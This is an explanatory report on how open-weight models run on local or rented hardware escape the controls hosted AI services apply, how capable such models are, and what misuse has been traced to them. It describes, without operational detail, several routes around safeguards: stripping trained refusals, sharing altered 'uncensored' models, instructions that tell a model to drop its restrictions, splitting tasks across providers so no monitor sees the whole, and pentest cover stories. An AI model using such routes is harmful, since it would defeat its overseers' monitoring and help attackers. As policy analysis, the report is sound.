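# How locally run AI models escape hosted safety controls, and what makes developers keep safeguards

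## What controls does a hosted AI service apply, and which are lost on local hardware?

Large language models are AI systems that produce text, computer code and instructions for other software. Each model consists mainly of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a developer sets by training the model on data. Most people use these models through a hosted service. The provider keeps the weights on its own computers and does not give customers a copy. Customers send requests and receive answers over the internet, either through an app such as ChatGPT or Claude or from other software through an application programming interface (API).

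Other developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models. People often call them open-source, although the developer may keep back the training data and code. Local use means running a model on hardware that the user controls, with no model provider in between. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions three advantages of local use: users need not send data to the model's developer, they pay only for computing, and no provider can alter or retire the model.

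The same independence removes most of the safeguards that hosted services rely on. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harmful use or harmful actions. It can be part of the provider's account system, the filters around the model, the model's weights, or the software that acts on the model's output. Its location largely determines whether it still works when the model runs on local hardware.

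### One request through a hosted service

A hosted AI service first checks the user's account. For ordinary work, such as finding out why a payment page keeps crashing, this means little more than a login, but providers now ask for more proof of identity before they open riskier capabilities. In April 2026, TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, would require government ID for some functions. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* names an outside firm, Persona, as its partner in the check. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, requires individual members of its programme for security researchers to pass an ID check and, since September 1, 2026, to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

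The request then goes to an input filter, which the provider also runs. The filter is usually a classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts text into acceptable and suspect. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes classifiers that check every request to the company's Fable models for offensive hacking techniques, biology that could serve either medicine or weapons, and a narrow set of AI development tasks. They also check everything the model reads, including files and web results, so an old file in the programmer's project could trigger a block even if the programmer typed nothing suspicious. That would be a wrong refusal, meaning a safeguard has stopped a legitimate request. Anthropic usually passes the blocked request to a weaker model, so the programmer still gets an answer.

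If the filter lets a request through, the model may still refuse it, because developers train models to refuse certain requests. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company trained its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials. Developers do this training before release, and its effects are stored in the model's weights, so there is no separate program to switch off.

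The provider also runs an output filter that checks the answer on its way back to the user. Anthropic's classifiers can cut off a reply partway through. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, for some traffic OpenAI holds the reply until a check passes and sends no text if the check fails. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a milder response. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to generate spam or malware, the company can add instructions to the system prompt (standing text that the model receives along with the conversation) to steer the reply instead of blocking it.

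To find the crash, a coding assistant also has to open files and run commands, and tool permissions govern these actions. Some go ahead automatically, while others bring up a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve the next step. A sandbox may also limit which files and network addresses the assistant can reach. Whoever runs the software around the model operates these controls. That may be the provider, another company that builds on the provider's API, or the user. OpenAI's developer documentation states that an application's own review of tool use and the sandboxing in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, are separate from the API's cybersecurity safeguards.

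The provider also keeps a log. Anthropic has retained customer data for 30 days since it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can spread many tasks over several sessions and accounts, so a system that judges each exchange and then discards it will miss the pattern. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found retention hard to accept, so in September 2026 Anthropic announced an option that leaves the logs in the customer's own cloud account. Under this option, Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic and send warnings to the customer, while the customer's own staff decide what to do.

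A hosted service can use its logs to decide which accounts to ban. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals. The total covers any breach of the company's terms, including use from countries it does not serve, so it shows how often Anthropic bans accounts but is weak evidence of how much harm the bans prevented.

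The provider can also change the safeguards for every customer at once, without customers installing anything. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity protections. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that by the end of the month the company had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also causes more wrong refusals in routine coding and debugging. An August update made the biology safeguards intervene less often. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in the company's tests a retrained filter cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%.

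Finally, the provider can withdraw the model. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the company disabled both models for everyone. It had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it could not cut off only foreign nationals. Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order but complied, and it restored access on July 1.

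### What a downloaded copy leaves behind

Shevlane (2022) named this kind of arrangement and set out a theory of it in *Structured Access*. Under structured access, the developer lets people use a model without giving them a copy of the model file. Shevlane divided the necessary controls into two groups. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping the use controls by altering the system or building another like it. For example, a developer who doesn't want a language model used for medical diagnosis can vet customers and turn away anyone with that purpose, but the vetting achieves little if those customers can get an unrestricted copy elsewhere.

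Shevlane thought a developer could not publish just enough of a model to allow good uses without also allowing bad ones, and gave the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers. Because its output was often offensive, the researchers released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could use the full model, and the others could not run it at all.

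Shevlane considered limits on copies that run on the user's own machine. A developer could give the software only to selected people, require a licence key that expires, bundle an output filter with the model, or encrypt the weights so that they work properly only with a secret key. Some products, such as self-driving cars, need such measures because they cannot rely on a connection. But Shevlane called this "an uphill struggle", since the developer cannot watch what happens on the machine or enforce rules there as a cloud provider can. Developers of ordinary open-weight models do not attempt it, because they release the weights so that anyone can run and change the model.

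The controls that AISI (2026) lists as lost closely match the steps of the programmer's request. The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor its use, impose classifiers on everyone who runs it, ban users, improve safeguards for all copies as weaknesses emerge, or withdraw the model. AISI describes the loss as permanent. People can copy the weights, share them and run them on private systems, so the developer cannot recall them. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) gives a small example, a model that someone trained on a notoriously hateful 4chan forum and posted on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Hugging Face soon took it down, but people could still download it elsewhere.

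Trained refusals are the exception, because they are part of the weights. In an informal test in May 2025, Sokhansanj gave the same requests to hosted services and to models running on a laptop. Most of the local models refused a request for potentially violent political content, as the hosted ones did. But the local models generally complied with a request for election disinformation, which all but one of the hosted services refused. The test was too small to estimate refusal rates, and both the models and the way they were run varied. Still, it shows that a downloaded model can keep some of its refusals if the user doesn't alter them. AISI says that someone who has the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

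A hosted model's safety depends partly on controls outside its weights. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations doing defensive security work. If Anthropic published the weights, the part of the difference that comes from filters and access rules would disappear.

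### The software around the model

A model alone cannot fix a payment page. It needs an orchestrator, software that turns a goal into calls to one or more models and carries out the actions they request. Coding copilots are one example. A model and an orchestrator form an agent when they work together on a task using tools such as a browser or a command line. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) uses the term "scaffolding" for much the same layer as the orchestrator, and includes in it extra prompts, memory, tool access and planning methods.

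The orchestrator sends the model the goal, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model only receives and produces text, so it can't open a file itself, but it can return a request to open one. The orchestrator decides whether to allow the request, opens the file, adds its contents to the record and calls the model again, perhaps dozens of times before the task is done. The instructions, the permission rules and the record of what the agent did on the computer are all part of the orchestrator, so a user who replaces it replaces all of them, even if the model stays on the provider's servers.

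The provider of a hosted model still filters each call, but it sees only what the orchestrator sends. This is partly true even of the provider's own software. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run on the user's machine with direct access to files while every step of reasoning goes to Anthropic. When such an agent operates the computer, its screenshots, keyboard inputs and files stay in the customer's environment.

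When people use a hosted model through another company's orchestrator, the provider's account checks work well only if that company helps enforce them. OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier* asks application developers to attach a scrambled code for each user. OpenAI can then cut off one person for suspicious activity, but may suspend the developer's whole organisation if the code is missing. The developer also has to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* lets customers choose whether to pass on such codes.

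A more basic limit is that one provider may see only part of what an agent does. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that a user may be able to build an agent from several companies' systems, each of which does too little to seem worth monitoring. An agent that books travel, for instance, might plan with one company's model, read web pages with another's, and handle passport details on a local model for privacy. Each provider would see only a fragment of the task, even if the task were harmful. Chan and colleagues raised this as a possibility and did not measure how often people do it. They also noted that users can bypass the companies that operate and serve AI systems by running downloadable agents on rented or private hardware, so they looked to cloud companies and the makers of online tools for some of the missing oversight.

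### Four arrangements

The choices of model and orchestrator are therefore separate, and together with the choice of hardware they produce four common arrangements. In the comparison below, a control "remains" if someone other than the user operates it by default. It is "editable" if the user can change or remove it, and "gone" if no outside party operates it, though the user can always install a substitute.

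| Control | Hosted model, provider's orchestrator | Hosted model, user's orchestrator | Open-weight model on rented servers | Fully local use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | Remains | Remains for the API customer; that customer must check its own users | Remains in part: the server company knows who pays | Gone |
| Input and output filters | Remain | Remain | Gone | Gone |
| Trained refusals | Remain | Remain | Editable | Editable |
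| Standing instructions and tool permissions | Remain, within the settings the provider offers | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Logs of requests and replies | Remain | Remain, for calls to that provider | Editable | Editable |
| Logs of actions on the user's machine | Editable, where the customer holds them | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Account bans | Remain | Remain | Remain in part: the server company can close the account, but the user can move the weights | Gone |
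| Safeguard updates | Remain | Remain for model and filters; editable for the orchestrator | Editable: the user decides whether to install them | Editable: the user decides whether to install them |
| Withdrawal of the model | Remains | Remains | Gone | Gone |

The largest change is between the second and third columns, where the provider hands over the weights. For hosted services, "remains" describes the default, but some contracts differ. Chan and colleagues noted that some providers already let business customers turn off logging and, in some cases, the safety filters. Hosted services can also let customers train a model further without giving them the weights, and according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company applies its checks to those customised versions too. Shevlane had hoped for a similar arrangement, in which customers could modify a model remotely while the provider kept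 its controls.

Rented servers fall between hosted services and local hardware. A company that runs an open-weight model for its customers is offering a hosted service, and can add filters and ban people like any other provider. A company that only rents out machines has much less control, because the customer runs the model. It still has a customer account and can see how much computing the customer uses. Sokhansanj considers data-centre use easier to oversee than local use, because it generally takes substantial investment and has a physical presence, whereas a local model can run on a laptop without a constant internet connection.

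Bollinger and colleagues describe an agent running entirely on the user's own hardware as having no billing relationship, no standard layer of governance and no third party able to see what it is doing. The operating system may record the agent's activity, but only someone with access to the machine can read that record. Outsiders can see almost no trace of the agent until it accesses someone else's system, and even then the only external sign may be a report from the person affected.

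## How capable are locally run systems, and what do they cost?

The lack of provider control matters more when a model is more capable. In 2026 the best open-weight models were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Most open-weight models of that class can be downloaded but are far too large to run on a home computer.

### How far open-weight models trail

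The most detailed measurements come from cybersecurity. In its July 2026 analysis, AISI matched each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases. It tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek.

One set of tests had 70 tasks, such as finding flaws in software or working out what a compiled program does. The easiest suited someone technical with little security knowledge, and the hardest called for ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February, at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

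AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Opus 4.5 had got about as far almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks, because it has few such networks and because a model can stall either because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The network also had no defenders to notice the attack.

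The lag was longer, at six to ten months, in AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag in general capability has not narrowed in the same way. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was about three months, according to the list of findings on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

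The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and came to a similar view. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, level with Opus 4.6 on cybersecurity and with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, overall. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
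|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning known browser flaws into working attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (security puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported software bugs) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
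| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

GLM-5.2 is nearly level in science and mathematics but far behind on PortBench. Every model scores above 90% in science and mathematics. PortBench is the only test in the table that CAISI keeps private, so developers can't have trained on it, even by accident. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it well below Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Published scores can therefore make the lag look shorter than it is.

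The lag also depends on which part of an attack the test covers. Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* that the security firm Semgrep found GLM-5.2 roughly level with Claude Mythos at spotting vulnerabilities. But on ExploitBench, where the model has to turn a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic released in April 2026 only to selected defenders.

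### The newer open-weight models

Two stronger open-weight models followed within ten weeks of GLM-5.2. The first was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July. In a joint UK AISI / CAISI assessment on the same simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable public closed models did so in six and seven. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, slightly above its result in CAISI's earlier run. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

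Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compared it with Mythos Preview and concluded that both can build complete attacks without human help. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the scores from two tests. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On the second test, 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. These rates are too low to show which model is better, but GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had both scored zero.

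CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, published on September 17, sounds less alarming than Anthropic's. According to Vonk, it put the model about four months behind the best US models, with 61.1% on ExploitBench against 100%. The results differ partly because CAISI takes the best of three attempts and gives partial credit, while Anthropic counts only complete attacks. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with a model from April, while CAISI compared it with the best available in September. The two findings agree, since a model that appears in August and nearly equals one from April is about four months behind.

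Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought one of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. In July, AISI cautioned that its estimate of how far open-weight models lag could not be used to predict whether they would repeat that jump. GLM-5.3 largely repeated it in building attacks.

Longer cyberattacks remain harder. In October the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) considered GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the ordinary coding and agent tasks that had lifted Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion. By contrast, they thought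 DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, did no economically valuable work despite attracting enormous attention.

### Downloadable does not mean usable at home

Open-weight models are cheap to use through a hosted service. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. However, V4-Pro made less progress than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already behind the frontier. It is fairer to compare the cost of tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On those tasks, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro.

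Someone who runs the model locally pays for hardware instead, and the main constraint is memory. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters. CAISI ran a version that stores each parameter in one byte, so the weights alone take up about 744 gigabytes (GB). A top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 GB and cost just under $2,500 in August 2025. Holding the weights would take 24 of these cards, which would cost nearly $60,000 without the machines to house them. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would halve the number of cards, usually with some loss of quality.

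Renting is far cheaper. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre processors, including Nvidia's H200, which has 141 GB of memory. Eight H200s have more than enough memory for the model. Vonk reports computing costs from Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 that come to about $2 per processor-hour. At that rate, eight processors cost about $16 an hour, or $128 for an eight-hour day. A well-funded criminal group or a small security firm could easily afford this, but the renter again has an account with the server company.

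Running a private copy can also cost more than using a hosted one. In one of Anthropic's sessions, GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller, 320-billion-parameter relative of GLM-5.3, took eight hours to turn a known Chrome flaw into a working attack. The session would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, while renting three H200s for the same time would cost about $48. The hosted price is lower because the service shares its processors among many customers, whereas a private user pays for all of the idle time. Local use therefore makes financial sense mainly for people who keep the hardware busy or already own it, and for others the attraction has to be privacy or control.

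Smaller models can run on home computers. OpenAI's gpt-oss family, released in August 2025, has a small version for machines with 16 GB of memory and a larger one for a single 80 GB data-centre card. The small one fits easily on a gaming card and on many laptops. That month, Epoch AI estimated that one RTX 5090 could run models that matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, the small gpt-oss model scored 62%, the same as OpenAI's o1-mini from eleven months earlier. LG's EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on the same test in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had reached the previous December. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practice may be somewhat longer.

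That estimate is more than a year old and covers only general questions and reasoning. Home models probably trail by more on long agent tasks and attacks on networks. A 2026 forecast also suggests a longer lag. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expects a single RTX 5090 to run a model of GLM-5.2's class in roughly 18 months, around the end of 2027. GLM-5.2 was about level with a February 2026 model on cybersecurity, so if Osman is right, that level of skill will have taken almost two years to get from a hosted service to one gaming card.

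### What the orchestrator adds

A model's results also depend on the software that directs it, though all of these comparisons treat capability as a property of the model. On the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, the security researcher Niels Provos argues that much of the ability to find new vulnerabilities lies in this software, the orchestrator. He built an open-source orchestrator and ran it with ordinary commercial models and with Z.ai's GLM 5.1, the open-weight predecessor of GLM-5.2.

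The system found previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects that had all been through years of automated testing and dedicated security review. GLM 5.1 found one of the more serious ones, a memory flaw that had gone unnoticed for eighteen years, and produced a working demonstration that the flaw was real. To switch from Claude to GLM 5.1, Provos changed only where the requests went and left the orchestrator as it was.

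This is good evidence that an older open-weight model can do work that people had associated with restricted models such as Mythos Preview. It doesn't show how much the orchestrator contributed, because Provos did not run GLM 5.1 on the same code without it. The closest he came to a comparison was an early trial on a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, which Anthropic had presented as a leading example of what Mythos Preview could find. The first version of the orchestrator identified the flaw but could not demonstrate it, and Provos, who had introduced the flaw in 1998, had to guide another model through the rest by hand. After he improved the orchestrator's instructions and record-keeping, investigations needed much less help.

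Results still depended on the model. Provos used the stronger Opus 4.7 to judge how serious GLM 5.1's discovery was. A much smaller model, considered for use on an ordinary workstation, could not run the workflow at all, so GLM 5.1 ran on Z.ai's servers throughout. GLM 5.1 also used an average of 27 million tokens per investigation, compared with about 10 million for the Claude models, which cancelled out most of the savings from its lower price. An investigation with GLM 5.1 cost about as much as one with Claude Sonnet 4.6 ($30) and much less than one with Opus 4.6 ($150).

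Companies make similar claims for their own orchestrators. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the security firm Aisle said in June its agent system was outperforming Mythos in several tests. If an orchestrator can make up for some of a model's weakness, the lag in practice may be shorter than the lag measured with a standard test set-up. AISI made a similar point about its own tests, in which it did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models.

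### What a delay of months is worth

If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, a provider's identity checks and filters can keep a dangerous capability from unapproved users with access to data-centre hardware for roughly that long. People limited to a home computer will wait longer.

The delay is useful only if defenders act before it ends. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models the time a defender takes to put protection in place as an exponential distribution. If that takes *m* months on average, the chance of finishing within *t* months is 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*). A defender who needs a year on average has a 28% chance of finishing within four months and a 44% chance within seven. If the average is three months, the chance of finishing within four rises to 74%. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a short delay helps organisations that patch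 quickly much more than those that patch slowly.

Not everyone faces the same delay. Commey points out that a capable attacker may get access sooner by stealing weights, training a copy on a hosted model's answers or paying an intermediary. Small defenders often have none of these routes and may have to wait longer. CAISI also switched off the US models' outer filters in its comparisons to measure their full ability, so the closed models' scores are for versions the public can't use. For someone without vetted access, an open-weight model could be the most capable attack tool available, even though it trails the frontier by four months.

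## How common is local use without safeguards, and what harm has been traced to it?

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who run AI models on their own computers, let alone of those who have removed the safeguards. A hosted service can count its users from accounts and logs, while a local model needs neither an account nor an internet connection, so its developer can't see what people ask it, as NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* pointed out in May 2026. Researchers have had to count what is publicly visible, mainly computers that strangers can reach over the internet and altered models on download sites.

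All local use bypasses the provider's controls, but counts of "uncensored" models include only copies whose trained refusals someone has also tried to remove.

### Computers that strangers can reach

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. By default it answers only requests from the same computer, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. An owner might do this to use the model from another device, without realising that anyone else can use it too.

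SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security firm, and Censys, a company that maps internet-connected computers, searched for these open installations over 293 days. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million sightings of 175,108 hosts (computers reachable over the internet) in 130 countries. About 36% of the hosts appeared only once, while 13%, or roughly 23,000, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. Sightings averaged about 24,700 a day, so the number of hosts open on a typical day was probably far below 175,000.

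Just over 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model ask other software to run code or fetch data. SentinelLABS regards the combination of tool calling and open access as the most serious risk it found. However, the figure is based on the features each host lists when queried, and a host can list tool calling without having the software that carries out the model's requests. The share of hosts on which a stranger could have run a command may therefore be much lower.

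SentinelLABS also found at least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, with a standard set of instructions for the model to drop its restrictions. This is a minimum because the researchers could check only instructions that were visible on a host. The count leaves out people who download a model with weights altered to remove its safeguards, since they don't need such instructions.

These percentages can't be applied to private use, because the scan misses anyone who leaves Ollama on its default setting. The total can't be scaled up either, since nobody knows what fraction of owners expose their machines to the internet. If one in ten did, 175,000 exposed hosts would imply 1.75 million installations, and if one in a hundred did, 17.5 million. The scan also included many machines that are not local use in the strict sense. SentinelLABS found 32% of the hosts on the networks of the largest cloud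 companies, the same share as on home and telephone networks.

Most of the hosts probably could not run a strong model. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, compared with 744 billion for GLM-5.2. Models this small can still write spam or phishing messages in bulk, and SentinelLABS warns that criminals could use the open hosts to do this while the owners pay for the electricity. Traffic from a home connection also looks like ordinary household traffic, which makes it harder to block. SentinelLABS does not trace any attack to one of the hosts.

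Exposure seems to be growing. Underhill reported in July that Censys had measured an increase of more than 60% over nine months (*Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*, 2026). The figure covers AI tools in general, and it could reflect more use, more carelessness or both.

### Altered models on download sites

Downloads give some view of use on machines that can't be reached from the internet. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "roleplay". Removing duplicates and other kinds of AI left 8,608 repositories, the pages that hold a model's files, as of September 9, 2025. They came from 1,303 accounts and made up about 0.4% of the more than two million models on the site.

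The search probably caught some models that nobody had stripped of refusals, since "roleplay" can mean interactive fiction. It also missed any altered model whose description didn't mention the change. The figure of 8,608 counts packages rather than distinct models. The busiest accounts appear to belong to individuals who convert models into new formats in bulk, and one held 1,593 repositories.

Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 unsafe prompts to see whether the altered models behaved as labeled. The prompts asked for content such as criminal instructions, election disinformation and biased material, and some tested specific EU or Chinese rules. OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the answers. Sokhansanj also graded a sample of 300 by hand and agreed with GPT-5 99.7% of the time on whether a model had complied with the prompt.

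The unaltered models complied with 19.2% of the prompts on average, and the altered ones with 80.0%. Among the unaltered models, a small DeepSeek release complied with 39%, while the other four averaged about 14%. For harmful instructions, such as scripts for phishing, compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. Size made no clear difference, and a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough for a home computer, ranked sixth.

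This is good evidence that altered models refuse much less, but the 80% applies only to the models tested. Sokhansanj chose one candidate from each model family, favoured large and recent ones, and required signs that someone had altered the model to remove restrictions, so a typical repository from the keyword search might comply less often. The test also counted partial answers as compliance and did not measure whether an answer would have helped a criminal. Some prompts concerned "social stability" under Chinese law, and many readers elsewhere would not consider them harmful.

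The repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads, not counting 837 repositories with no figures. By comparison, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model that people often run locally, had 38.4 million. Downloads are also a poor guide to the number of users. Hugging Face publishes no count of individual downloaders, and someone who runs a model on rented machines may download it again whenever a new machine starts, so one person could account for hundreds of downloads a year. On the other hand, a single download can supply any number of copies, and Hugging Face can't track files that people share directly or get from other sites.

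Still, a download of an altered model is a better sign of local use than a download of an open-weight model in general. Many companies host standard open-weight models, but Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models. People who want an uncensored model usually have to run it themselves, on their own hardware or a rented server. Over half of the repositories contained files in a format designed for consumer hardware, and the most common model size, about 8 billion parameters, fits on a mid-range gaming card.

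NPR reported that by May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. Software now automates these alterations, which once took an expert, so part of the increase may come from hobbyists publishing more versions for much the same audience.

### What people do with models that don't refuse

Some of this use is lawful and useful. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without refusals help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. A researcher at a US government-supported counterterrorism centre said that police could use such a model to simulate terrorist attacks. A hosted model might refuse both kinds of request because they closely resemble an attacker's. Other users have more ordinary reasons, including privacy and annoyance at mistaken refusals. Several people on X said they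 had used altered models to generate pornography, the legality of which depends on what it shows and where they live.

The evidence of criminal use in NPR's report is thinner. According to the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a building in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted AI to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another recommended a program that removes them. These accounts show that people with criminal aims know about altered models and are interested in them, but not that a model gave useful help or that anyone carried out a plan.

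Discussion of the gravest harms is still about what could happen. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) sets out nine testable predictions about how the first such attack might occur by cyber, biological or chemical means, along with two hypothetical scenarios. Sokhansanj cites a more concrete demonstration, in which researchers produced basic malicious software with an uncensored model and then improved it with a more capable model that still had its safeguards. If a criminal worked this way, the hosted model's provider would see only the later part of the job.

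### Attacks that used open-weight models

Cyberattacks provide much stronger evidence of actual harm. In a 2025 forecast, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected most hacking groups to rely on commercial and open-source models rather than build their own. By autumn 2026 it was seeing the results, and in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), posted on November 24, it warned of attacks that relied on AI agents. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had observed this rise since September. The agency attributed the attacks' low cost to attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Such resellers sell access to somebody else's hosted service.

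The NCSC did not say how many attacks relied on open models and how many on resold access. It said that the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses and that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Johnson (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that victims suffered anything from outages to compromised systems. According to the NCSC, AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which is a harm even if the techniques are old.

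The phrase "open models" is also ambiguous, because an attacker can run DeepSeek's weights privately or send requests to a company that hosts them.

The evidence on ARTEX, the attack software that the NCSC singled out, suggests that hosted access is common. ARTEX is an orchestrator that its developer released in July 2026 for penetration testing, which is authorised hacking. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) explains that it has no model of its own and connects to outside providers' models, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, and DeepSeek and other Chinese models. When investigators analysed copies under attackers' control, they found mostly Chinese models, and DeepSeek's Flash family was by far the most common. The FBI says these models attract attackers because they are capable, low in cost and show no visible safeguards when the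 attacker describes the work as penetration testing.

If a cheap hosted model answers requests that come with a plausible cover story, an attacker gains little by buying hardware to run a model with its refusals removed. The FBI does not say what share of ARTEX users connected it to a model on their own machines, and some may have. But the arrangement the FBI describes most closely matches a hosted model with the user's own orchestrator, where the provider could still filter requests and close accounts.

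Attackers using ARTEX stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another campaign, they targeted customers of a cloud backup service from the software company ConnectWise. The FBI's alert of November 13 reports that this campaign enabled access to more than 2,250 of those customers' accounts, but the version in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), six days later, refers only to attempted sign-ins. The weaker claim is safer to rely on. In some intrusions, the attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

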